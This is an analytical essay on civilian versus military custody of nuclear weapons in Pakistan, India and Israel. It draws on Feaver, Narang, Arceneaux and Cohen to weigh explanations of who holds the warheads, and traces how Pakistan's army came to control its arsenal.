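# Civilian and military custody of nuclear weapons in Pakistan, India and Israel

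## What custody of a nuclear weapon means

Custody of a nuclear weapon means physical possession and care of the weapon or its parts. The custodian guards the store, keeps the keys and maintains what is inside. Custody does not include the right to order the weapon's use, which usually belongs to a president or prime minister. In Pakistan, the custodian is the army. In India, civilian scientific agencies have long kept the most important parts of the weapons. Israel has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons, but researchers believe a civilian agency under the prime minister looks after them.

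None of the three countries joined the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. Together they own about 450 of the 12,187 warheads that Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate existed worldwide in January 2026, in *World nuclear forces*, a survey in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Born, Gill and Hänggi (2010) argue in *Governing the Bomb* that any state with nuclear weapons has an obligation to prevent their accidental or unauthorised use and their diversion into other hands. Much of that work falls to the custodian, including when nobody is close to ordering a launch.

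### Four kinds of control

People who ask "who controls the bomb?" usually conflate four kinds of control. The first is use authority, the recognised right to order nuclear use. The second is command of the missiles, aircraft and submarines that would carry the weapon. The third is custody of the weapon. The fourth is the power to appoint and dismiss the people who hold the other three. That power is a large part of what scholars call the civil-military balance, meaning how far civilians can direct, choose and remove the leaders of the armed forces.

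In a hypothetical republic with twenty warheads, the constitution allows only the president to order their use. An air force general commands the missiles, and the atomic energy agency keeps the warheads in its own vault, some distance from the missile base. The prime minister appoints both the general and the agency's director. Even a lawful order from the president has no effect unless the director releases the warheads and the general accepts them. Without the director, the general has only unarmed missiles. The prime minister has no right to order a launch, but could determine whether the president's order takes effect by replacing a reluctant director with a willing one.

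If the government moved the vault to the missile base and gave the general the keys, a launch without the president's order would still be illegal. But one organisation could now carry out such a launch, which previously required two.

Real governments have split these functions too. About 100 to 120 American bombs sit at air bases in allied NATO countries, by Kristensen and Korda's estimate. Belgian, Dutch, German and Italian aircraft could deliver some of them in a war, but the bombs stay in the custody of the US Air Force. South Africa, which once had six weapons, kept them disassembled in peacetime. According to the political scientist Vipin Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, putting one together took political, military and scientific representatives. (NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications.)

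Civilian control depends partly on who can appoint and dismiss commanders, which is easy to overlook because diagrams of nuclear command seldom show it. A civilian who chairs the committee in charge of the weapons but cannot dismiss the general who runs their storage has less control than the title suggests.

### The always/never dilemma

Nuclear weapons should always launch when the proper authority orders it and never otherwise. The political scientist Giles David Arceneaux calls meeting both demands a fundamental problem for any system of nuclear command. Specialists call it the always/never problem, a name Peter Feaver gave it. The two demands conflict. Locks, separate storage and extra signatures help prevent launches without a proper order, but each adds a step that may fail in a war, when the capital is under attack and the telephones are dead. Dispersing weapons and letting crews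 fire without contacting headquarters make it more likely that an ordered launch will happen, but they also give more people the ability to start a nuclear war.

Specialists call the restraints negative control and the arrangements that keep weapons usable positive control. The difference is clearest if an enemy kills the head of government. If negative control dominates, the weapons stay unusable until a lawful successor reaches the people holding them, and an enemy who knows this has a reason to attack the leadership. Surviving units can still retaliate if positive control dominates, but they could also fire on a false report or because one commander decided to. Narang describes the first kind of force as failing safe and the second as failing deadly.

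*Command and Control of Nuclear Weapons in India* (Ramana and Borja, 2019) repeats an account that V. S. Arunachalam, a former head of India's defence research organisation, gave the American scholar Stephen Rosen in the 1990s. Arunachalam said that if a nuclear strike destroyed New Delhi, a certain theatre commander would open a safe, take out a book and follow its instructions from the first page. Rosen judged the system rudimentary but adequate for India's needs. The account is one participant's testimony, and it describes a military officer acting with no living civilian above him. Keeping civilians in control is harder because India and Pakistan are so close that a missile fired by either would arrive before leaders had much time to deliberate.

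Feaver also supplied the usual terms for the two approaches, assertive and delegative control. Under assertive control, civilians keep the means of using the weapons to themselves, while under delegative control they give the military those means in advance. The terms concern the ability to fire, which a government can hand over while keeping the authority. Narang cites Britain's Trident submarines, which carry all the information needed for a launch, so the crew is able to fire without necessarily having the authority to do so.

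A country can also move from one category to another. According to Narang, every nuclear state hands over the ability to fire at some point, but some do so in peacetime, some early in a crisis and some very late in a war. Where the warheads are in peacetime may therefore be a poor guide to who could use them in the second week of a conflict.

### Cores, mating, locks and two-person rules

A warhead's core, or pit, contains the fissile material, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Without it there can be no nuclear explosion. A government can therefore leave the cores with one organisation and the rest of each warhead with another, so that neither has a working weapon. Ramana and Borja cite reports that India did this for years, with the armed forces holding only the missiles and aircraft.

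A warhead is mated when it is mounted on its missile or aircraft and de-mated when it is stored separately. De-mating is a form of negative control that needs no advanced technology, which is one reason states with small or new arsenals use it. However, it delays any use of the weapons, and its protection ends as soon as the government assembles them in a crisis. It is also hard to use with submarines, because a crew on patrol cannot return to port to collect warheads.

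Storing warheads away from their launchers, known as de-mating, does not determine who has custody of them. Analysts believe that Pakistan and India both store all or most of their warheads this way, but soldiers hold the weapons in Pakistan, while civilians have held the key parts in India.

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that stops anyone from arming a warhead without a code. Soldiers can guard a complete weapon for years without being able to use it, provided that somebody else keeps the code. If the local commander also has the code, the lock still helps against thieves but does not restrain the commander. Narang notes that specialists have always regarded PALs as a way to delay unauthorised use rather than rule it out. He adds that it is unclear what physical controls, if any, would remain on Pakistan's weapons once the army had assembled them for war.

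Two-person rules are simpler and forbid anyone to reach a weapon, or take a critical step with it, alone. Ramana and Borja report that Shyam Saran, a retired diplomat who had chaired India's National Security Advisory Board, said in a 2013 speech that India applies such a rule to both its armaments and its delivery systems. The rule protects against a single disloyal or confused person. It protects much less against an improper order from a superior to whom both people answer, so it matters whether the second person comes from another organisation.

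### The three arsenals

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and has about 170 warheads. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025*, expect the total could reach around 200 by the late 2020s. The National Command Authority, a committee of civilians and senior officers under the prime minister, formally controls the weapons. Its military-run secretariat, the Strategic Plans Division (SPD), manages and guards them.

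India first tested a nuclear device in 1974 and declared itself a nuclear weapons state after five more tests in 1998. It has about 190 warheads, which the prime minister controls through the Nuclear Command Authority. Two civilian organisations, one for atomic energy and one for defence research, have reportedly held the warheads' cores and non-nuclear assemblies. Kristensen and Korda think India may now occasionally send about 12 warheads to sea on a single submarine, but they stress that this is very uncertain.

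Israel probably has about 90 warheads, though under its policy of opacity the government neither confirms nor denies that they exist. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nuclear Notebook* (2022) gave the same figure, but it is a cautious estimate. Kristensen and Korda's *Israeli nuclear forces* places it at the lower end of a range that some analysts extend to 300.

The table divides Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026 by the means of delivery.

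| Country | Aircraft | Land-based missiles | Sea-based missiles | Other stored warheads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 36 | 126 | 0 | 8 | 170 |
| India | 48 | 104 | 12 | 26 | 190 |
| Israel | 30 | 50 | 10 | 0 | 90 |

These numbers are less certain than they look. For India, analysts start from an estimated 730 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium, give or take 170. At roughly four kilograms a warhead, that would be enough for between 140 and 225. They then choose a figure within that range based on how many launchers India has. The Week's *How big is India's nuclear arsenal* (2026) reports that the Federation of American Scientists, a US research organisation, reached about 190 this way in September 2026, with more than 160 of them for launchers already in service. The uncertainty is greater for Pakistan, whose fissile material could in theory supply between 308 and 569 warheads.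 Kristensen and colleagues estimate 170, largely because the country has too few launchers for more and probably keeps some material in reserve.

The agreement between the published totals is also weaker evidence of their accuracy than it seems, because most of what the public knows about the size of these arsenals comes from one small team. Hans Kristensen leads the federation's nuclear project, is the first author of the SIPRI estimates and writes the Bulletin's notebooks with his colleagues.

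### How good the evidence is

On custody itself the record is thinner still, and its quality differs greatly between the three countries.

Pakistan has published the statutes behind its nuclear command, which set out who sits on the National Command Authority and what powers it has, but they don't show whether the members use those powers. The government discloses almost nothing else. It has never revealed the size of its arsenal, and Kristensen and colleagues find that details of nuclear policy usually come from retired officials speaking for themselves. One of them, Samar Mubarakmand, said in 2013 that Pakistan keeps each warhead in three or four parts at as many locations and assembles it "only at the eleventh hour". He had directed the country's National Defence Complex and was in a position to know, but this is one man's account from thirteen years ago. Even recent public events can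 be hard to establish. During the fighting with India in May 2025, the prime minister reportedly called a meeting of the National Command Authority, but the defence minister later told a television channel that no meeting had taken place.

India's main official text is a short press statement from January 2003. It names the Political Council, the ministerial half of the Nuclear Command Authority, as the "sole body which can authorize the use of nuclear weapons". It also mentions alternate chains of command for retaliation but does not describe them. The armed forces later published a joint doctrine in which the final decision belongs to the prime minister alone and the military's Strategic Forces Command "controls all of India's nuclear warheads". This is difficult to reconcile with the reports of cores and assemblies in civilian hands, which Ramana and Borja also cite. Custody may have changed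 by the time the officers wrote, or they may have meant control in wartime, but the published documents do not settle the question.

There is almost no official information about custody in Israel. Western governments normally omit Israel from lists of nuclear-armed states (Kristensen and Korda 2022), and people with inside knowledge have good reason to keep quiet. In 1986 the former nuclear technician Mordechai Vanunu described the programme to the *Sunday Times*. Israeli agents kidnapped him, and he spent 18 years in prison. Outsiders therefore rely mainly on historians, above all Avner Cohen, for what they know about Israeli custody.

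Scholars have often filled such gaps by reasoning from general principles. Feaver (1992), in *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations*, proposed a deductive framework because reliable data on new nuclear states were scarce. Narang wrote 27 years later that analysts still infer many countries' command arrangements from their nuclear strategies. Such inferences are reasonable first guesses, but using them to explain custody can be circular. If an analyst concludes that Pakistan's army must hold usable weapons because Pakistan plans to use them early in a war, that conclusion cannot then serve as evidence that war plans determine who gets custody. A fair test of that claim requires independently established facts, such as a statute, a dated order or eyewitness testimony.

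## Three explanations of who gets custody

Scholars have three main explanations for why soldiers hold nuclear weapons in one country and civilians in another. The civil-military explanation is that civilian leaders keep the weapons from officers they fear, while an army that dominates the government keeps the weapons for itself. The threat explanation is that custody depends on a country's enemies and technology, so any government with little warning of attack, or with missile submarines, will give its weapons to the people who would fire them. The founders explanation is that whoever built the bomb in secret keeps it, and later governments inherit the arrangement.

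Most of this literature is about who is able to fire nuclear weapons rather than who has custody of them. An army headquarters may hold every warhead in the country and still keep its field commanders from using them, so a theory of when commanders get usable weapons doesn't necessarily explain who has custody day to day.

### The civil-military balance

Peter Feaver gave the best-known version of the civil-military explanation in *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations*. In *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations*, Arceneaux (2015) quotes Feaver's two propositions, one about civil-military relations and the other about time pressure, and tests them against India and Pakistan.

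Feaver reasons that a new bomb enters an existing power structure, so the people who already compete for authority in a country will compete for control of the bomb. He expects delegative control where civil-military relations are stable and assertive control where they are volatile. He calls relations stable where the military is a strong institution that runs many of its own affairs but has stayed out of politics. They are volatile where there is a history of coups, or where leaders have politicised the armed forces by using extraordinary measures to control their officers.

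Firm civilian control can make military custody more likely, although many people would expect the opposite. Civilians who trust their officers risk little by handing over the weapons, and doing so makes the force more likely to survive an attack. If they fear a coup, they have good reasons to refuse. Arceneaux (2021), in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, adds that central control denies rivals resources and autonomy, and lets a ruler use the weapons as a symbol of authority.

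Feaver's proposition works best where civilians make the decision. Arceneaux points out that the terms "assertive" and "delegative" normally assume that they do, although generals have governed Pakistan for much of its nuclear history. He argues that an army that intervenes in politics can set up the nuclear arrangements it prefers. Following Scott Sagan and others, he expects such an army to prefer offensive plans and freedom from outside control.

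If both arguments are right, civilian custody should appear only in the middle of the range, where civilians are strong enough to keep the weapons and worried enough about their officers to want to. Civilians who fully trust their officers would give them the weapons, and officers who dominate civilians would take the weapons or never give them up.

Whether India supports Feaver's theory depends on how its civil-military relations are classified. In 2015 Arceneaux counted them as stable because nobody had attempted a coup since independence. Since India also had assertive control, he concluded that Feaver had the relationship between stability and control backwards. However, Feaver's definition of stability requires a military with considerable autonomy, and in 2021 Arceneaux rated the autonomy of India's armed forces as low. Early Indian governments abolished the post of commander-in-chief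 and placed a civilian ministry between the officers and the politicians. If those count as extraordinary control measures, India supports Feaver. The testimony of Arun Prakash, a retired admiral, also supports him. Prakash told Arceneaux that civilians feared giving the military a source of domestic power.

The civil-military explanation can also become circular. If analysts call an army dominant because it controls the bomb, its dominance can't explain why it controls the bomb. Arceneaux avoids this by measuring autonomy only in conventional military affairs. He asks who chooses senior commanders, who decides on deployments and doctrine, and whether officers have a formal role in advising the government. Cause and effect may also run the other way. CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, has asked how nuclear weapons changed civil-military relations in the states that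 acquired them. An army might gain custody for some other reason and become more powerful as a result, so a fair test has to measure the civil-military balance before the government decided who would hold the weapons.

### Narang's decision sequence

Vipin Narang made the civil-military balance one part of a larger theory. He developed its categories in an article on Pakistan and India, *Posturing for Peace?* (2010), and the full theory in a book, *Nuclear Strategy in the Modern Era* (2014). The theory explains a country's nuclear posture, meaning what it wants its weapons to achieve and how it prepares to use them. Narang distinguishes three postures:

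- A country with a catalytic posture threatens to reveal or use its weapons so that a powerful friend, usually the United States, will intervene on its behalf.
- A country with an assured retaliation posture threatens to strike back after a nuclear attack.
- A country with an asymmetric escalation posture threatens to use nuclear weapons first, against a conventional invasion.

*Roundtable, Volume VII, No. 17* (McAllister, Coe and colleagues, 2015) reviews the book. Two of the reviewers, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Alexandre Debs, explain how Narang expects a government to choose. The government works through up to four questions and stops when it has an answer.

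1. Does the country have a reliable patron that would come to its aid? If so, it chooses a catalytic posture.
2. If it has no patron, does a nearby enemy have stronger conventional forces that could threaten its existence? If so, it chooses asymmetric escalation.
3. If it has neither a patron nor such an enemy, do its civilian leaders keep the military under tight control? If so, they choose assured retaliation.
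4. If they trust the military instead, can they afford asymmetric escalation, the most expensive posture? If so, they choose it, and otherwise they settle for assured retaliation.

Narang uses Feaver's two words differently. For Feaver, "assertive" describes how a government controls its nuclear weapons. In the third step, Narang uses it to describe the relationship between politicians and officers, which the Arms Control Association's *Posture Matters, but Stability Matters More* summarises as tight control by civilian political authorities.

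Narang links custody to a country's nuclear posture. A country that relies on asymmetric escalation needs weapons that troops can fire even if they lose contact with the capital, so he expects it to give them that ability early in a crisis. A country that relies on assured retaliation can wait until very late, possibly until after a nuclear strike. A government with a catalytic posture may never have to give soldiers a usable weapon, because technicians could carry out a test or visibly assemble a device.

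These predictions are much firmer for wartime than for peacetime. Asymmetric escalation requires troops to receive the weapons in time, but a civilian agency could in principle deliver them if it stored them close to the bases.

The sequence gives the civil-military balance a smaller role in the three countries than one might expect. According to Narang, Pakistan had a reliable patron in the United States from 1986 to 1991, and afterwards faced India, a stronger neighbour, without one. The second question therefore decides Pakistan's case without reference to the power of its army.

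Israel had a patron until 1990, which in Narang's theory determines its posture for that period. Since 1991, Narang finds, Israel has had no reliable patron, no superior enemy nearby and politicians who trust the army. It can also afford the most expensive posture, so the theory predicts asymmetric escalation. Narang classifies Israel's actual posture as assured retaliation and accepts that the theory does not fit this case.

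India is the only one of the three countries for which the civil-military question gives the right answer. India has no patron. Mountains protect it from China, and its conventional forces are stronger than Pakistan's. Its civilians keep the military under tight control, so Narang expects India to adopt assured retaliation.

Coe and Debs both ask whether the theory needs domestic politics. Narang applies it to nine cases, covering six countries, three of them in two different periods, and it explains eight. In Coe's shorter version, a country under severe threat chooses a catalytic posture if it has a patron and asymmetric escalation if it doesn't, while a country that faces no such threat chooses assured retaliation. This version also explains eight of the nine cases. It correctly predicts Israel's posture after 1991 but not France's. Debs credits a similar version with seven or eight, depending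 on whether China counts as conventionally weak.

Coe's reasoning about Israel is persuasive. After the United States destroyed much of Iraq's military power in 1991, Israel could defeat its neighbours with conventional forces. Using nuclear weapons early would have risked provoking them to retaliate with their own weapons of mass destruction, which would have erased Israel's advantage.

The score also depends partly on judgements about patrons. Coe objects that Narang treats the United States as South Africa's patron, although Narang himself puts the chance of American intervention only slightly above zero. Yet Narang finds that Israel lacked a reliable patron after 1991, even though American arms and political support continued. Arms Control Wonk (2015), a specialist blog, also found his account of Israel's change of posture less persuasive than his account of Pakistan's. All these scores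 measure posture, so a theory could get all nine right and still be wrong about who holds the warheads.

### Threat and technology

Feaver's other proposition is that time pressure leads to delegation. He calls this pressure time-urgency, meaning how much a country's leaders need the arsenal ready for immediate use. It depends on how likely they think war is, how vulnerable the weapons and the command system are, and what the weapons are for. Arceneaux explains that a government under such pressure may be unable to tolerate the delays of assertive control.

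The argument is strongest when an enemy could destroy a country's weapons within minutes, because the government can't count on scientists to bring the cores from another site in time. A small arsenal, little territory and a nuclear-armed neighbour all make the problem worse. Even a prime minister who distrusts the generals may conclude that the enemy knows weapons in a civilian vault would never be used.

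New technology can have the same effect even without a new enemy. Submarines on patrol have to carry their warheads, and some land-based missiles now come in sealed canisters with the warhead already fitted. Narang suggests that India might keep central control of its land-based missiles until the end of a war, while its submarine crews gain the ability to fire as soon as they go to sea. The threat explanation could apply to only part of an arsenal.

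"Threat" can mean at least two things: a nuclear first strike that destroys the arsenal or kills the leadership, or a conventional invasion that the country's own army can't stop. A government that fears a first strike needs weapons that will survive it, perhaps by being hidden or at sea, while one that fears invasion needs them near the front before its forces are overrun. Arceneaux cites Cold War France, which gave its First Army short-range nuclear weapons so that the Soviet Union could not win even a limited objective. He thinks that Pakistan's arrangements are likewise a response to India's conventional strength rather than to the risk of a nuclear first strike.

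Whether threat seems to explain custody can depend on how threat is measured. In his 2015 paper, Arceneaux used an index of national power based on steel production, energy use, population, military spending and the size of the armed forces. On this index, India was weaker than China, and Pakistan was weaker than India. He also counted the border India and Pakistan share, which exposes both equally. He concluded that threat could not explain their different custody arrangements, because both were under threat.

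By 2021 Arceneaux had changed his assessment of India, arguing that mountains limit what China can do with its superior forces and that Pakistan is too weak to threaten India's existence. Pakistan's major cities, by contrast, lie close to the border with a stronger enemy. On this reading, the two countries do face different levels of conventional threat. This seems a better measure of the threat than steel production, which doesn't show whether an army can cross the Himalayas. But China and Pakistan can both strike India quickly with nuclear weapons, which by Feaver's reasoning should push India towards delegation.

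Feaver is therefore a source for both the civil-military and the threat explanations. Both predict civilian custody in a secure country whose government fears its officers, and military custody in an exposed country whose government trusts them. They conflict when a country is both exposed and prone to coups, as Pakistan is. Feaver's framework has no rule for deciding which pressure determines custody in that case.

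Narang puts external threats first, while Arceneaux combines external and domestic threats. If a country faces a superior neighbour but its regime is secure at home, Arceneaux expects it to give the military usable weapons in peacetime. If the regime also faces serious threats at home, he expects what he calls conditional control, in which the weapons are held centrally in peacetime but commanders can use them early in a crisis. If the regime faces only a domestic threat, he expects assertive control. The military's autonomy determines who has control only where neither threat exists.

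Arceneaux places Pakistan under conditional control and India among the countries where the military's autonomy determines who gets custody. Six years earlier, he had described Pakistan's control as strongly delegative and civil-military relations as the most powerful explanation. His later classification describes Pakistan's peacetime practice better, but the change also shows that scholars can rank the causes differently after reclassifying the same arsenal.

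The threat explanation shows why soldiers must receive nuclear weapons in time for a crisis, but its main weakness is that it doesn't show why they should guard the weapons in peacetime. Its supporters reasonably reply that troops need practice. Narang warns that if forces receive the weapons only once a crisis begins, people with little experience of handling them will have to learn under extreme stress. A government worried about this might give the military custody from the start, or at least train soldiers alongside the civilian custodians.

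### The founders

If custody was settled before a country had a usable weapon, threats and the civil-military balance may not matter much. Cohen (2019) argues in *Israel's NC3 Profile* that Israel's arrangements grew out of choices that its first prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, made in the 1950s. Ben-Gurion, who was also defence minister, created an atomic energy commission inside the defence ministry but kept it separate from the army. Cohen thinks this signalled that the nuclear organisation was very different from the military, and that nuclear matters belonged to the national leader. He calls such early legacies Israel's "nuclear DNA".

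Cohen's history suggests a mechanism behind the metaphor. Ben-Gurion bypassed the generals, almost all his ministers and parliament's normal oversight, so the people who might have claimed the weapons for the army had little part in the early decisions. In 1962, after a private debate among political leaders, he decided that the army would remain a conventional force. In 1966 another prime minister, Levi Eshkol, approved secret founding documents for a civilian weapons agency, which later acquired its own facility for storing and assembling the weapons. Each step made a transfer to the army more disruptive, because the army would have had to take over the staff and buildings or create its own.

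Social scientists use the term path dependence for early choices that persist because they become hard to reverse. On this explanation, the organisation that made the weapons keeps them even after the original reasons for giving it custody have disappeared. Later leaders may leave the weapons with that organisation even if they trust the army completely. Custody should change only when an event such as a coup or a defeat in war ends the organisation's control.

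The evidence from India is similar. Arceneaux, citing George Perkovich's history *India's Nuclear Bomb*, reports that civilian politicians and scientists alone supervised the programme's development. He also quotes the political scientist Gaurav Kampani, who found that the air force was the only service that knew anything about the work on usable weapons before 1998. Even the air force had a marginal role until the early 1990s. When India tested in 1998, the scientists had decades of experience with the devices, while the army and navy had none.

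But the founders explanation is hard to separate from the civil-military one in India's case. The program's founders were civilians, and according to Prakash, civilians also feared what the military might do with the weapons. Either would be enough to explain why the military didn't get them. Telling the two explanations apart would require a period when that fear clearly faded. If the scientists kept custody anyway, the founders explanation would look like the better one.

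For Pakistan, this explanation's prediction depends on who counts as the founder. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, a civilian, started the weapons programme in 1972. He put a close friend in charge of the atomic energy commission and tried to keep the army out. General Zia ul-Haq overthrew him in 1977, before Pakistan had a weapon. Civilians should have kept Pakistan's weapons if the founder is whoever starts a programme, but the army qualifies as the founder if the term means whoever controls the programme when it produces its first usable weapon.

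The later date is more sensible, because until then there is no weapon to guard. But supporters of the founders explanation should use it for every country, not only to make the explanation fit Pakistan. The later date also has a drawback, which is that the founders and civil-military explanations then predict the same custodian in Pakistan too, because Zia's coup made the army both the dominant political force and the founder in this sense.

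Cohen doesn't attribute everything to Ben-Gurion. He describes a secret understanding of 1969 between President Richard Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir, under which the United States would tolerate Israel's weapons as long as Israel neither declared nor tested them. Israeli officials took this to mean that the weapons should stay unassembled, with the cores away from the aircraft and missiles. Foreign policy therefore gave Israel another reason to separate the parts. It didn't by itself require civilians to hold the cores, since two branches of the army could have kept the parts separate, but it made civilian custody easier to maintain. Cohen says it is unknown whether Israel still separates the parts now that it has submarines.

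### Regime type and the civil-military balance

Regime type, meaning whether a country is a democracy or an autocracy, is distinct from the civil-military balance, since an army may be strong in a democracy or weak under an autocrat. India is a democracy with civilian custodians, and Pakistan has had long periods of military rule, but this contrast does not show that democracy itself produces civilian custody.

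Britain is the clearest example of a democracy whose military holds the weapons. Arceneaux reports that in 1948 civilian leaders asked the heads of the armed forces to work out how to bring nuclear weapons into the services. A committee of only senior officers took on the job. At the military's suggestion, the Royal Air Force received custody of all the components. It stored the cores and the casings in separate compounds but controlled both, and the weapons had no electronic locks. When the nuclear role passed to submarines in 1969, the navy took complete weapons to sea.

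British civilians accepted military custody because they trusted the officers, not because they were too weak to refuse. The officers had long had considerable freedom in military planning and had stayed out of politics. This is very close to Feaver's description of stable relations. The military has custody in Pakistan too, but while a British government could take the weapons away from the navy, it is doubtful whether an elected Pakistani government could take them away from the army.

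Autocracies vary as well. Narang reports that China stores its warheads in a central depot, apart from the missiles, and that every increase in readiness apparently needs approval from the chair of the Central Military Commission. He thinks the reasons may include relations between the Communist Party and the army and the absence of a severe conventional threat. China's arrangement is tight political control, but it is not civilian custody. North Korea may come closer to civilian custody, though the evidence is thin. Arceneaux cites an assessment that a committee of the ruling party probably manages the warheads in peacetime and would release them to military units on Kim Jong Un's authority.

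Narang has applied the same reasoning to Iran, which does not have the bomb. In an article published by the Rising Powers Initiative, he predicted that a nuclear-armed Iran would keep its weapons under the tightest possible central control, partly for civil-military reasons. An autocrat who fears military officers may therefore have as much reason as an elected prime minister to keep the weapons from them.

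Pakistan returned to elected government in 2008, but Arceneaux finds that the army chief and the Strategic Plans Division kept firm control of the nuclear programme. If regime type decided custody, the elected government should at least have been able to reopen the question. An election can change a country's regime type within weeks, but the army's power over appointments and policy may last much longer.

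### What each explanation predicts

The three explanations often predict the same custodian today, but they differ more on what happens when conditions change. If a country sends its first armed submarine to sea, the threat explanation predicts that sailors will gain custody of the warheads on board. The founders explanation predicts that the old civilian agency will keep its role. Under the civil-military explanation, custody depends less on the submarine than on whether the government trusts the navy.

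In the table, "founders" means the people who ran the programme when it produced its first usable weapon, and the civil-military balance refers only to conventional military affairs. Israel's first entry follows Narang's judgement that politicians there trust the army.

| Explanation | Pakistan | India | Israel | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil-military balance | The army keeps the weapons, even under elected governments, until civilians can direct and dismiss its leaders. | Civilians keep the key parts for as long as they distrust the officers. | The military receives the weapons, because civilians trust it. | Civilians trust their officers but still withhold the weapons, or custody stays the same long after the balance has changed. |
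| Threat and technology | The military holds the weapons, because a stronger enemy is close and they may be needed early in a war. | Civilians can keep the parts of weapons on land, but the military gains custody of those on submarines and ready missiles. | The military holds the weapons when the country fears invasion without a reliable patron, and whenever they are at sea. | Civilians keep physical custody of warheads on patrolling submarines or ready missiles, or a country under severe time pressure leaves its weapons in civilian stores. |
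| Founders | The army keeps the weapons, because it ran the programme when the first ones were made. | The civilian scientific agencies keep their role, even as threats, technology and trust change. | The civilian nuclear organisation keeps the weapons, even if its name and structure change. | A government transfers custody to an organisation that did not build the weapons, without a coup or similar break. |

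## Pakistan to 2025: how the army came to hold the arsenal

In 1993 a civilian president handed the files on Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme to the army chief. This put army headquarters formally in charge, for the first time, of a programme the army had not started. The prime minister has chaired the National Command Authority since 2009, but officers still store and guard the warheads and plan their use.

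Much of this history comes from Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired brigadier who once directed arms control at the Strategic Plans Division (SPD) and who has interviewed participants, including a former army chief. He is well informed, but he helped to run the institution he describes, so his criticisms of it deserve more weight than his praise.

### Bhutto's programme and Zia's coup

Pakistan's generals rejected nuclear weapons before any civilian leader pursued them, as Feroz Khan recounts in *Pakistan* (2012). In the mid-1960s Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, then foreign minister, urged the military ruler Ayub Khan to buy power reactors and a plutonium extraction plant from France. Ayub refused because he feared damaging the alliance with the United States and thought modern conventional forces would deter India better. His successor, General Yahya Khan, was too absorbed in domestic crises to pursue the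 idea.

Bhutto came to power in December 1971, after Pakistan had lost a war with India and, with it, the eastern half of the country. Within weeks he summoned the country's scientists to Multan and put his friend Munir Ahmad Khan in charge of the atomic energy commission. After India's nuclear test in 1974, he turned a slow effort into a crash programme. He ran it through a committee of ministers, civil servants and scientists that was left unnamed for secrecy. In 1976 he gave the scientist A. Q. Khan a separate project to enrich uranium, with direct access to the prime minister.

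Bhutto kept army commanders out of these decisions, but he could not build the bomb without the army's help. Military engineers worked on the enrichment plant, and the army supplied barracks and ammunition depots and advised on test sites. The committee's coordinator was a major general, but he worked as Bhutto's military secretary, not for the army chief. The officers knew the project's purpose but not its technical details.

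After his coup in July 1977, General Zia ul-Haq kept most of Bhutto's senior civil servants, including the defence secretary, Ghulam Ishaq Khan. But he removed the military secretary from nuclear work and had his own chief of staff coordinate it instead. He also ordered the army to defend the enrichment plant at Kahuta.

For the next eleven years, General Zia controlled the programme more than the army did as an institution. He was both president and army chief, and the scientists briefed him personally. General Mirza Aslam Beg became the army's second-in-command in March 1987 but did not learn the details of the programme until he succeeded Zia as army chief. By the time Zia died in a plane crash in August 1988, Pakistan had enough fissile material to put together a few devices at short notice. Scientists had built the programme and Zia had directed it, but army headquarters did not have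 custody, so the army can be called the arsenal's founder only if Zia's role is counted as the army's.

### How army headquarters got the files

Zia's death returned the programme to a civilian, Ghulam Ishaq Khan, who as chairman of the Senate became president under the constitution. He knew more about the weapons than anyone else in government, having sat on the coordinating committee throughout Zia's rule. General Pervez Musharraf, a later military ruler, wrote in his memoir that Ishaq Khan, being a civilian, brought in the army chief, who from then on managed nuclear development on the president's behalf. The president still had the final say on decisions and money.

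The elected prime minister was in a weaker position than either Ishaq Khan or General Beg. Benazir Bhutto, Zulfikar's daughter, won the election of November 1988. Before she took office, Beg told her that the army would support her if she backed Ishaq Khan for president, kept the foreign minister, took no revenge on Zia's family for her father's execution and stayed out of the armed forces' internal affairs. She accepted. The last condition mattered most for custody, because it limited her influence over the officers who were now helping to run the programme. The president could also dismiss her government, and he did so in August 1990.

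Benazir Bhutto maintained that the president and the army never kept her fully informed about nuclear matters. On a visit to Washington in June 1989, she accepted a detailed briefing on Pakistan's programme from CIA director William Webster. According to Feroz Khan, the president and the army chief never trusted her after that and hid classified details from her.

Beg denies that anyone kept her out. He told Feroz Khan that Munir Ahmad Khan and A. Q. Khan had both briefed her in detail soon after she took office. He said that he, she and the president agreed in 1989 to stop producing weapon-grade uranium, make no new bomb cores, conduct no nuclear tests and transfer no technology, and that her consent was the most important of the three.

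Both accounts could be partly true, because a briefing in Bhutto's first months in office would not have told her what the army and the scientists were doing a year later. The American specialist Peter Lavoy writes in *Pakistan's Nuclear Posture* (2007) that Bhutto, the president and Beg decided during a crisis in 1990 to warn India that Pakistan would strike Indian nuclear sites near Bombay if India attacked Kahuta. She therefore seems to have had a say in some nuclear decisions, but there is much less evidence that she could find out for herself what condition the weapons were in. No published document settles the dispute, and Beg and Bhutto both had reputations to protect.

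The army's custody dates from July 1993. President Ishaq Khan and Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif had spent months trying to remove each other, until the army chief, General Abdul Waheed, pressed both to resign. The interim prime minister was a former World Bank official who had been living in Washington. Ishaq Khan did not trust the interim government with the weapons programme, so before leaving office he gave General Waheed responsibility for it, along with all its documents. A section of army headquarters called the Combat Development Directorate coordinated the work for the next five years.

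A civilian handed the weapons over to the army voluntarily, although it had just forced him from office. Feroz Khan mentions no law or cabinet decision behind the transfer, and later civilian leaders did not reverse it. Benazir Bhutto returned as prime minister that autumn, with a president from her own party, but left the files at army headquarters because she did not want to antagonise the officers, civil servants and scientists who ran the programme. Although she was legally the country's chief executive, the army coordinated the programme in practice. But the army had no legal authority over the scientists, who could go to the president, the prime minister or the army chief as they pleased. A. Q. Khan exploited this gap in authority to sell nuclear technology abroad.

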